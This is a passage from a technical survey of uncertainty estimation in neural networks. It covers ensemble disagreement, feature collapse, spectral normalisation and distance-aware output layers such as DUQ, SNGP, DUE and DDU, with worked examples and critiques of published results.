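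Disagreement was higher on chess games, chemical formulas, sheet music in text form and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. It followed a power law there too, although the exponent could differ. Disagreement therefore seems to fall on all these kinds of text, but remains higher on the unfamiliar ones. They were only moderately unfamiliar, though, since some of these models had probably seen such text in training.

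Convergence can be uneven in smaller models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models became most alike early in training, when they predicted words by overall frequency and ignored the context. They then diverged sharply. Later, the larger of these models slowly converged again, while the smallest never did. On rare words, the finished models disagreed more than they had before training.

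Few users can afford to train several large models from scratch, and the cheaper alternatives reduce disagreement much more than size does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split single training runs into branches that saw the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted law, branching halfway through removes about 63% of the disagreement between independent runs, and branching at 62.5% of the run removes about 70%. Training only small add-on weight matrices from that later point, a common way to fine-tune language models, cut the remaining disagreement by a further factor of two to four. That leaves roughly a tenth of the disagreement that separate training would give.

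## Novel inputs mapped onto familiar features

Ensemble members that differ in many ways can still agree about a new input if each member's feature extractor maps it to nearly the same feature vector as a familiar input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this mapping "feature collapse".

### A discarded direction

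In one example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ both follow a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors, and does not depend on x₂. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂, so the feature extractor may learn something like h(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

The input (1, 8) has a second value eight standard deviations from the mean, so no realistic training set contains anything like it. But its feature is 1, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0). Whatever function g the output layer applies, g(h(1, 8)) equals g(h(1, 0)), so both inputs get the same prediction and uncertainty. This holds for both a softmax and a Gaussian process on the features.

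Real networks may keep a little information about x₂. An output layer could amplify it, but would then also amplify every irrelevant difference of the same size between training inputs.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show what this does to a whole plane. They trained a network to separate two Gaussian blobs, then computed the features of a grid of unrelated points. The network had squeezed the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both blobs landed on top of one class.

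Test accuracy does not show whether a network maps novel inputs onto familiar features. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two small networks on the half-moons dataset, and both reached about 99% accuracy. In a two-dimensional projection, the features of the two classes overlapped in one network and were better separated in the other.

### When members discard the same direction

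In the example, x₂ varies across the training set, so any weight on it adds noise to the logits and raises the loss. Training therefore pushes that weight toward zero in every member. But in a direction where the training inputs never vary, each member keeps its own random starting weights unless weight decay removes them.

Suppose x₂ was always zero in training, and member m has a logit gap of 3 + wₘx₂ at the input (1, x₂), where wₘ is its weight on x₂, left over from initialization. At x₂ = 8, the gap is 3 + 8wₘ, so how closely the members agree depends on how much these weights vary between them.

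| Standard deviation of leftover weights | Chance that one member dissents | Chance that five are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Practically 0 | Practically 100% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 57% |
| 1 | 35% | 12% |

Ensembles are confident far from their training data in some experiments but not in others. The ensemble that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on the half-moons in 2020 was certain everywhere except along the decision boundary. They attributed this to a lack of diversity. Liu, Lin and colleagues reported a similar result in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). Their ensemble of ten 12-layer networks, trained on two flat ovals of points, was confident about a separate, unseen cluster.

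In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on the same data can respond differently to the same unfamiliar input, with low entropy in one, high entropy in another and middling entropy in a third. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and tested them on pictures of clothing. In two architectures without residual connections, the features of the clothing overlapped with those of the digits. Ensemble members can still disagree when this happens, since a boot could land among the 2s in one network and among the 6s in another. Their disagreement would then show that the boot is unfamiliar, even though neither network's features would.

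### Ordinary distances and bounded inputs

Unlike saturation, feature collapse can happen with pixel values between 0 and 1, because it requires only that the features omit a difference between the new input and the training data.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in networks trained on a single kind of image. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on microscope images of colon tissue and tested it on images of other things. The table shows the share of those other images that passed as familiar at a threshold that accepts 95% of colon tissue images. The methods in the last two columns both score an image by its distance to the nearest training images, but in different feature spaces.

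| Test images | Softmax confidence | Distance in the network's own features | Distance in features of a general pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 12.4% | 0.1% |
| Tissue types left out of training | 59.1% | 40.0% | 67.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to lost features, but the table only partly supports this. Almost all the textures passed as familiar on softmax confidence, but most of them failed the distance test on the same network's features. Those features had kept most of the difference between the textures and the training data, but the output layer did not use it. The digits are better evidence of collapse, since more than a quarter of them passed each test.

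The paper also gives a theorem for training that minimises the number of bits the features keep about the input, minus β times the number of bits they carry about the label. If every training image shows tissue, the properties that mark an image as tissue don't help to tell the classes apart. Keeping them only increases the loss, so the best features contain none of them. Ordinary cross-entropy has no term for the bits kept, so real networks need not discard all of these properties. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that compression may be incomplete and that their tests do not measure the lost information directly.

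### How a Gaussian process can reward collapse

Since a Gaussian process becomes uncertain away from its data, placing one on learned features seems a natural cure. In deep kernel learning, the network and the Gaussian process train together to maximise the log marginal likelihood of the N training targets y:

log p(y) = −½ log|C| − ½ yᵀC⁻¹y + constant

Here C = s²(K + nI), where K holds the kernel values between the training inputs' features, s² is an overall scale and n is the noise relative to that scale. The last term before the constant measures how well the model fits the targets. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

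s² = yᵀ(K + nI)⁻¹y / N

and with this value the fit term equals −N/2 whatever the features are. van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that the network can then raise the likelihood only by shrinking the determinant |C|. If two training inputs have identical features, two rows of K are identical and its determinant is zero. Training therefore rewards a network for moving features together, and without noise the reward has no limit.

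The targets still matter, because the best s² depends on them. Suppose there are two training inputs, with kernel value ρ between their features, and s² is refitted for each ρ with n = 0.01. Compared with ρ = 0, the log-likelihood changes by ½ ln[(1.01 + ρ)/(1.01 − ρ)] if both targets are 1, and by the negative of that amount if they are 1 and −1.

| ρ | Determinant of K + nI | Change, equal targets | Change, opposite targets |
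|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | +1.43 | −1.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | +2.30 | −2.30 |
| 1 | 0.02 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

So the objective pulls inputs with the same target together and pushes inputs with opposite targets apart.

The determinant involves only training inputs, so the argument does not directly show that novel inputs are mapped onto familiar features. A link is plausible, though, because a network can merge two training inputs by ignoring the direction that separates them. It would then also merge a novel input that differs from them only in that direction.

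van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two deep kernel models on CIFAR-10, with and without a feature extractor designed to preserve distances. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 49.8% to 95.9% for one model and from 87.6% to 95.8% for the other. But the extractors also had different architectures, VGG-19 without the constraint and a Wide ResNet with it. A plain Wide ResNet with a softmax and no constraint reached 93.2%, so the architecture may account for much of the gain.

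### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers also gather their features together. Late in training, when the training error has stopped falling but the loss has not, the features of each class converge on a single point. The class means become equally long and as far apart as possible, and the output layer ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean. This is neural collapse, which Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish from feature collapse. They measure it by

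(variance of the features within classes) / (total variance of the features)

and count a layer as collapsed when this ratio is below 0.2.

Neural collapse concerns inputs from the training classes. A network could map every cat to one point and every dog to another and still put a mouse somewhere else. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. For networks that learn tasks one after another, it derives that under neural collapse with weight decay, the features of classes outside the current training data shrink to the origin. The prediction is then uniform, as it is for the constant solution with balanced classes. But this is a limit of idealised training, and real networks can behave differently, as the clothing that landed among the digits shows.

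Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the ratio at every layer. It fell below 0.2 well before the end of the network. With spectral normalisation, a constraint on the weights (explained below), it fell below 0.2 only at the final layer. Even without the constraint, a nearest-mean classifier matched the network's final accuracy using features from some intermediate layers where the ratio was above 0.2.

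The method takes the features from such a layer and needs no retraining. Using an intermediate layer makes sense because later layers cannot restore a difference that an earlier one has removed. With a VGG-16 trained on digits, it raised the AUROC for detecting clothing from 93% to 100%. With a ResNet-18, the AUROC was 99% either way. However, the ratio is computed from familiar images alone, so a layer can pass the test and still map a new object onto the features of a familiar one.

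### Features that preserve distance

The other approach is to train the feature extractor so that it cannot merge distant inputs. The usual requirement is that h be a bi-Lipschitz map, meaning that for some positive constants k₁ and k₂ and every pair of inputs,

k₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ k₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The extractor h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ fails the lower bound because k₁ would have to be zero. The extractor (x₁, 0.5x₂) satisfies both bounds with k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 1, and maps (1, 8) and (1, 0) to features 4 apart.

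A gradient penalty encourages this through the loss. In the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, each class has a score that measures how close the features are to that class's centre. If S(x) is the sum of these scores, the penalty is

λ (‖∇S(x)‖² − 1)²

The two-sided gradient penalty discourages gradients that are too small or too large. Penalising only large ones gave clearly worse uncertainty on the half-moons, since a constant function satisfies that version perfectly. But a single gradient covers only one direction. If S(x) = x₁, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere and the penalty is zero, although S ignores x₂. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation speculative. In their later comparison, the penalty also made training take about 3.5 times as long.

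Invertible layers rule out exact collapse. One common design splits its input into two halves, u and v, and outputs u and v + F(u), where F can be any network. Subtracting F(u) recovers v. The network must keep as many values in every layer as the input has, which takes a lot of memory, and it can be hard to train. Invertibility also doesn't prevent near-collapse. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂/1000) is invertible, but it puts (1, 8) only 0.008 from (1, 0).

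Spectral normalisation is the most widely used of these techniques. It relies on residual blocks, which output x + g(x), where x is the input and g is a learned function. The method aims to keep g from changing too quickly. If g(x) = max(0, Wx + b), g multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm by multiplying a vector by W and its transpose, and if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, it scales W down to bring the estimate to c.

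### Ten residual blocks

Suppose g has Lipschitz constant a, which means that ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ a‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. The difference between a block's two outputs is

(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket is at most a times as long as the first. When the two point in opposite directions, the sum has at least 1 − a times the original length. When they point the same way, it has at most 1 + a times that length. With L blocks in a row these factors multiply, so if a is below 1,

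(1 − a)^L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)^L ‖x − x′‖

Liu and colleagues base their method on this result. For ten blocks, the factors are as follows.

| a | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

With a = 0.9, two inputs at a distance of 1 could have features only one ten-billionth apart, a difference that 32-bit arithmetic would lose for features of normal size. A network can reach these limits. If the learned part of every block multiplies x₁ by 0.9 and x₂ by −0.9, each block multiplies x₁ by 1.9 and x₂ by 0.1. Ten blocks turn (x₁, x₂) into roughly (613x₁, 10⁻¹⁰x₂). This extractor satisfies every constraint but effectively discards x₂.

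### Limits used in practice

Convolutional networks lose even this weak guarantee. Liu and colleagues set c to 6 for their Wide ResNet because smaller limits reduced accuracy, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3 in 2021. Once a reaches 1, the lower factor is zero or negative, so the inequality guarantees nothing. For example, a block with g(x) = −x has a = 1 and maps every input to zero.

The true Lipschitz constant of each block may differ from the nominal limit of 6, however. Liu and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the norm is imprecise for convolutions and that other layers rescale the result. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers in trained networks had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, so they constrained those layers too.

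*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that no map to a space with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the Wide ResNet reduces them to 640 features. At any image, a tiny step in at least 2,432 independent directions therefore leaves the features unchanged, to a first approximation. Many such steps can lead far from the original image while barely changing the features. If each step has length ε and the whole path has length D, each step changes the features by an amount proportional to ε², so the total change is proportional to Dε and can be made as small as one likes by taking smaller steps.

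Smith and colleagues used this to search for distant images with nearly the same features, and found some. Such images need not look like photographs, so the features may still preserve distances between natural photographs. They explain that downsampling, which keeps only every second pixel or so, removes fine detail but preserves coarse patterns. They proved that a residual block with *a* below 1 also preserves coarse differences if coarse patterns dominate the difference between the two images.

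The proof requires the learned part of each block to shrink the coarse difference between pairs of images. In tests on pictures of clothing, it always did so when the spectral normalisation limit was below 1. With limits of 3 to 9, it did so for at least 85% of pairs in every block, and with no normalisation, for at least 86%. This helps to explain why natural images stay apart, but not why spectral normalisation would help.

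Liu and colleagues did measure an improvement while keeping the architecture fixed. They placed a Gaussian process on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100% is perfect. Adding spectral normalisation raised the score from 97.6% to 99.0% for house numbers and from 88.7% to 90.5% for CIFAR-100 objects, each figure having an error of about 1 point. These gains are much smaller than the comparison between VGG-19 and the Wide ResNet suggested.

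### Pixel distance and meaning

Even a tight guarantee would preserve distances between pixels, which may not correspond to differences in content. In a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.2 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 6.4. Replacing an object that covers 8 by 8 pixels, with each of those pixels changing by 0.5, moves it only 4. The brighter picture of the same scene is therefore further from the original than the picture with a new object in it.

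Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve meaningful distance, because the upper one limits the response to meaningless changes and the lower one ensures some response to meaningful ones. But both bounds treat all changes of the same length alike. The brighter image's features must move by at least 6.4k₁, and those of the image with the new object can move by at most 4k₂. The object can therefore move the features more than the brightening does only if k₂/k₁ exceeds 1.6. Ten blocks with a = 0.02 guarantee a ratio of at most 1.49, so it cannot. With a = 0.9 the ratio can be as high as six trillion, so the bounds allow the features to respond mainly to the object or hardly at all to it.

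Franchi and colleagues add that in high-dimensional spaces, most samples are almost equally far from one another, so distance in the input space may carry little information. Forcing a network to represent irrelevant changes can also make it less accurate. Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the task, as van Amersfoort and colleagues noted about their example in 2020. With the same training data, a value of x₂ far outside the normal range should raise an alarm if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet.

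Using features learned from a wide range of images is another way to preserve differences in content. Across ten of the single-domain datasets that Yang and colleagues tested, 0.9% of images from other domains passed as familiar when they measured distance in the general pretrained model's features, compared with 25.8% in the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The pretrained features did worse on new classes from the same domain, where 79.7% of images passed as familiar, compared with 64.4% in the fine-tuned features.

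## Output layers that measure distance from the training data

In the colon-tissue experiment, most textures lay far from the training images in the network's feature space, yet the softmax layer was confident about almost all of them. A softmax layer computes its logits from dot products, so its confidence depends on how far a feature vector lies from the decision boundaries, not on whether any training example is nearby. Several methods replace or supplement this layer with one that responds to distance from the training data.

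### What counts as distance-aware

In 2020, Liu and colleagues called a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of

d(x) = average of ‖x − x′‖² over the training inputs x′

The distance should suit the data. For sentences, it could measure how much their meanings differ.

With Euclidean distance, the definition makes d(x) the squared distance from x to the mean of the training data, plus a constant. If the data form two tight clusters at −5 and 5, d is 25 at the empty midpoint and 50 at either cluster, so the midpoint counts as closer to the data than either cluster does. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) drops the square, but then d is 5 at both clusters and everywhere between them. Both papers give the Gaussian process with a radial kernel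 as the classic distance-aware model, although its high variance between the clusters violates the definition as written. That variance depends mainly on the distance to the nearest training inputs, which is presumably what the definition was meant to capture.

### The argument for a uniform prediction

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument. The training data determine how labels behave in the region they cover, but outside it the labels could follow any rule. Because nobody can minimise the expected loss under an unknown rule, Liu and colleagues minimise the largest loss any rule could cause.

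The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). With ten classes, a uniform prediction scores 0.9 whatever the label. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores 0.009 if it is right and 1.809 if it is wrong. Any prediction that isn't uniform gives some class less than 0.1, and if that class is the true one, the score is worse than 0.9. The strategy with the best worst-case score is therefore to keep the learned prediction inside the familiar region and predict uniformly outside it. Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of losses that includes the Brier score and the log loss.

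The 2022 paper states two premises in a footnote: the labels of unfamiliar inputs are adversarial, and the classes are so different that every mistake is serious. The first premise is often false. On average, the confident prediction above scores better than the uniform one if it is right more than 50.5% of the time. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary network correctly classified 79% of CIFAR-10 images corrupted with effects such as blur and noise. At that accuracy, the confident prediction has an expected score of 0.39. The second premise is false for a pickup truck shown to a classifier whose classes include "truck", an example that Liu and colleagues give.

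The argument also holds only if the true label is one of the classes. If a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number, no class is correct, so the prediction can't be scored. A uniform prediction is still useful as a warning in that case.

Liu and colleagues describe distance awareness as a necessary condition for the optimal prediction, but they prove less than that. The optimal prediction depends on whether an input belongs to the familiar region. Distance is one way to estimate this, and a density estimate or a classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs could also be used. If the region's boundary were known, the optimal prediction would switch abruptly to uniform there. A gradual loss of confidence makes sense because the boundary is uncertain. The argument is most convincing where a confident mistake does far more harm than an unnecessary warning.

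### DUQ and its class centroids

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class c a weight matrix W_c and a point e_c called its centroid. The score of the class is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

where f(x) is the feature vector, n is the number of entries in the centroid, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance.

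The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with K_c as the probability of "yes", and adds up the cross-entropies. For the correct class, −log K_c is proportional to the squared distance, so an example far from its own centroid still produces a large gradient. Researchers had abandoned earlier radial networks partly because their gradients vanished for such examples and their centroids were unstable. In DUQ, gradient descent adjusts only f and the matrices W_c. Each centroid follows a running average of its class's transformed features, and weight decay keeps the centroids from drifting apart indefinitely. A gradient penalty discourages feature collapse.

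At test time, DUQ predicts the class with the largest score. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives DUQ's uncertainty as 1 minus that score. The software library *probly* (2026) sets σ to 0.1. With that value, an input scores 0.61 if the root-mean-square difference between its transformed features and the centroid is 0.1. The score falls to 0.14 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.01 at 0.3.

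The scores don't have to add up to 1, so DUQ can give every class a low score at once, which a softmax cannot do. In a ReLU extractor, the features along a ray usually grow without limit, and every score then tends to zero. This resembles the guarantee for radial basis function networks, which was based on distances between raw inputs. But DUQ measures distances between features, so a novel input that the extractor maps onto a centroid gets a score of 1 for that centroid's class.

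A low score can mean either that an input is ambiguous or that it comes from outside the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous input between two centroids is far from both, so it also scores low. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that DUQ can place the centroids of overlapping classes close together, but they had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues also reported that DUQ's training did not converge on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

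### SNGP and its random cosines

The method that Liu and colleagues proposed, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), puts a Gaussian process on the features h(x). An exact one would have to invert a matrix with a row for every training example. SNGP instead passes the features through D fixed random cosines, with D = 1,024 in the image experiments:

φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b)

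The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. The product of one cosine's values for two inputs splits into two terms by the identity 2 cos(a) cos(a′) = cos(a − a′) + cos(a + a′). The second averages to zero because b is random, and the first averages to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). So the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) approximates the radial kernel, and the Gaussian process becomes a linear model with D weights per class.

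Gradient descent trains the extractor, with spectral normalisation, and the output weights β. During the last pass through the data, SNGP also adds up the matrix

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability predicted for the class on example i. Its inverse is the covariance that a Laplace approximation assigns to the output weights. For a test input, the logit is m = φ(x)ᵀβ and its variance is v = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). SNGP divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax, so everything takes a single pass through the network.

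Suppose there is only one training example, with a target logit of 4. Assume squared loss, which makes the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equal to 1, and enough cosines to reproduce the kernel exactly. Let r be the distance between the test and training feature vectors, and let k = exp(−r²/2). The test logit is then 2k, and its variance is 1 − k²/2.

| Distance r | Variance | Logit | Logit after division | Probability |
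|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The variance doubles between the near and the far feature vector, but this has little effect on the probability. The division reduces a logit by a factor of at most √(1 + π/8), or 1.18. Without it, the first two probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.77. The probability falls mostly because the logit shrinks as the influence of the training example fades with distance. A larger kernel amplitude would strengthen the division. Liu and colleagues chose the amplitude on held-out data and found that it made little difference to the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

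Cosines don't decay, so with a finite number of them the logit keeps oscillating around zero far from the data, typically by about ‖β‖/√D. Liu and colleagues saw such oscillations when they fitted a curve in one dimension.

The second is more serious. van Amersfoort and colleagues showed in 2021 that the variance shrinks as the training set grows, even where there are no data. They fitted SNGP to two separate groups of points. With 1,000 points, its uncertainty in the gap was wide, but with a million it was as narrow as in the groups. This happens because φ has only D directions. If N training examples covered them evenly, the variance at every input would be about 1/(1 + N/D), which is 0.51 for a thousand examples and 0.001 for a million. Real data cover some directions much better than others, so the variance falls unevenly, but still everywhere. An exact Gaussian process has infinitely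 many directions, so some always remain unexplored.

The variance shrinks more slowly in classification. An example that the network classifies with 99% confidence has a weight of only 0.0099, so it takes about a hundred such examples to lower the variance as much as the single example in the table did.

### DUE and its inducing points

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), the alternative that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed, keeps the radial kernel exact and summarises the training set instead. It learns a few points in feature space, called inducing points, and a Gaussian distribution over the function's values there. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between inducing points, k(x) the vector of kernel values between them and the input, and k₀ the prior variance. If the Gaussian has covariance S and its mean differs from the prior mean μ by a, then

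mean = μ + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹a

variance = k₀ − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(K − S)K⁻¹k(x)

DUE initialises its inducing points by clustering the features of a random subset of the training data and placing one point at the centre of each cluster. Gradient steps then jointly adjust the extractor, the inducing points, the kernel's settings, a and S. These steps maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which equals the expected log-likelihood of the labels minus a penalty for moving the Gaussian away from the prior. This objective encourages feature collapse, which spectral normalisation counteracts.

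Far from every inducing point, k(x) goes to zero, so the mean returns to μ and the variance to k₀, however large the training set. In the one-dimensional test, DUE's uncertainty in the gap was about the same with a thousand points as with a million. A classifier, however, learns a separate constant μ for each class, so its prediction far from the inducing points is uniform only if these constants are equal. When class sizes are very unequal, the constants may well favour the most common class.

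Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and they lengthened a training pass from 103 seconds to 107. The model measures distance from these ten learned points instead of all 50,000 images, much like DUQ. Unlike DUQ, it also handles regression. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used it to predict how patients would respond to a treatment and to decide which cases to refer to an expert.

Liu and colleagues had less success with inducing points. On a similar one-dimensional problem, their version predicted negative values between the two groups of data and beyond them, instead of returning to zero. They attribute this to where the inducing points lay and add that newer variants may not have the problem.

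### DDU and its separate density

In deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer. They train an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then pass the training set through it once more to compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of each class's features. If π_c is the share of examples in class c, the density of a feature vector z is

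q(z) = Σ π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), summed over the classes

A low density means the input is unfamiliar, whatever the softmax probabilities are. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

Far from the data in feature space, DDU's density tends to zero, but this doesn't change the softmax prediction, whose confidence can still tend to 1 along a ray. DDU therefore protects only users who check the density first, whereas SNGP's predicted probabilities already include its uncertainty.

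The Gaussians could also classify the input, since they give a probability for each class. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because one Gaussian per class generally can't give both the best-calibrated classifier and the best density. The first requires maximising the likelihood of the labels given the features, and the second requires maximising the likelihood of the features. In an artificial dataset with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the fitted Gaussians' class probabilities showed no ambiguity for an example that the wrong labels had made ambiguous.

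Separating the two uncertainties helps most when choosing which examples to label. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the most uncertain ones from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy by 240 labels. A network trained on digits chosen by softmax entropy never got above 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy but the network learns little from them. Choosing by a deep ensemble's mutual information also avoided the ambiguous digits.

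Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class takes many examples. A Wide ResNet has 640 features and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so each empirical covariance matrix is singular. DDU therefore needs some correction before it can compute a density.

### An extrapolation grade for atoms

Simulations of atoms especially need a measure of distance that takes little compute, because they make predictions at millions of steps. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) added such a measure to models that cover a large part of the periodic table. Training one such model can take thousands of GPU-hours, so an ensemble requires a lot of compute.

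Their grade resembles DDU's density. For each chemical element, they cluster the feature vectors of the training atoms and compute each cluster's mean μ and covariance Σ. An atom with features z belongs to the nearest cluster, and its grade is

γ = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) / θ

The numerator is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. The threshold θ is the median distance of the cluster's training atoms plus three robust standard deviations, so γ = 1 marks the edge of the familiar region for every element. Between 2% and 5% of the training atoms lie beyond it. Computing the grade slows a simulation by about 6% at most.

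In controlled tests, the grade was higher for atomic arrangements unlike the training data. One model was trained only on aluminium in its normal crystal structure. Its grade was high near a missing atom and returned to normal within a few atomic layers. Every arrangement in a different crystal structure had a grade above 1. For another model, 28.9% of the atoms in a large dataset it had not been trained on had grades above 1. The average force error was 8.4 eV/Å for those atoms and 0.12 eV/Å for the rest. For a model of the same architecture whose training data also included that dataset, only 3.0% of the atoms had grades above 1.

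Lysogorskiy and colleagues also used the grade to collect data. They pushed a simulation of solid aluminium toward higher grades, collected 200 structures, and continued training the model on them. On liquid aluminium, the resulting model had a force error of 18.4 meV/Å, compared with 37.9 meV/Å for a model trained on 200 structures from an ordinary simulation. Below about 700 kelvin, it was slightly less accurate than the other model because it had fewer examples from that range.

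### The distance depends on the features

The same work shows how much the choice of features matters. Lysogorskiy and colleagues computed the grade from three sets of features and compared it with a three-member ensemble. The table gives the rank correlation between the force error and each score averaged over neighbouring atoms.

| Score | Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar dataset | Notices stretched crystals |
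|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Grade, projected features | 0.51 | 0.65 | No |
| Grade, normalised projected features | 0.50 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Ensemble of three | 0.69 | 0.80 | Yes |

The last hidden layer depends on only 17 numbers, whereas the positions of seven neighbouring atoms already have 18 degrees of freedom. Different arrangements can therefore have identical features. The second set comes from a random projection of 7,194 numbers computed earlier in the network. It had the best correlations of the three but failed to detect stretching in all six elements tested. As neighbours move out of range, these features shrink toward the origin, which lies inside the broad cloud of training features. Normalising the features and recording their original length separately fixed this but slightly lowered the correlations.

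The score with the higher average correlation thus still failed seriously in some cases. Ensemble disagreement tracked the force error better than any of the distances did, even on the unfamiliar dataset. One likely reason is that some arrangements are hard to predict even with similar training examples nearby. The members' predictions can differ on these arrangements, whereas distance depends only on where the training inputs lie. However, the ensemble needs three evaluations, and its members can still share errors.

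A suitable distance is even harder to specify for language. Liu and colleagues note that adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Their definition requires a suitable distance but doesn't provide one. They suggest that data augmentation can provide part of it by training the network to ignore changes such as a small rotation and respond to changes that matter. This works only near the augmented training examples.

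### Far inputs that have an answer

Even a good measure of distance from the training data doesn't show whether a model can answer a query. In the chirp experiment, distance did worse than chance at identifying the queries whose answers the underlying law determined. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) gives a more everyday example. If a network has learned from photographs of cats and dogs, a cartoon of a cat and a photograph of a rabbit both lie outside its training data, but only the cartoon has a correct label among the network's classes. A distance-aware layer may lower its confidence on both, and then it rejects cartoons that the network could have classified.

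Liu and colleagues accept that distance from the training data is not always the right measure. They consider distance from the decision boundary more suitable for finding ambiguous inputs when the test inputs resemble the training data. SNGP's probabilities combine both distances, because the logit depends on distance from the boundary and the variance depends on distance from the training data.

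### Competing explanations of the same data

A distance-aware layer could flag the red square from the colour and shape example, on which an ordinary ensemble was unanimous, if the extractor keeps both colour and shape. The red square then lies at some distance from every training example. But if the extractor keeps only colour, the red square has the same features as a red circle, and none of the four output layers flags it.

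Distance also doesn't show why an input is uncertain. Two members that rely on different features would give the red square opposite labels, so their disagreement would show that labelling it could settle whether colour or shape determines the class. A green triangle may be even further from the data, but its label would not settle how to classify red squares. Gillis and Trappenberg class DUQ, DUE and DDU as single deterministic networks, which have neither several members nor a distribution over weights to sample from. SNGP has a distribution over its output weights, but Fortuin and colleagues point out that the Laplace approximation fits a single Gaussian around one solution and that SNGP omits uncertainty about the rest of the network.

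Distance-aware models can also be combined in an ensemble. Liu and colleagues train several SNGP models from different seeds and average their predictions, and they recommend this wherever the computing budget allows. Fortuin and colleagues do the same with a variant of SNGP that also learns how noisy the labels are for each input. Each member should lower its own confidence far from the data, while members can still disagree closer to the data about where the boundary between classes lies.

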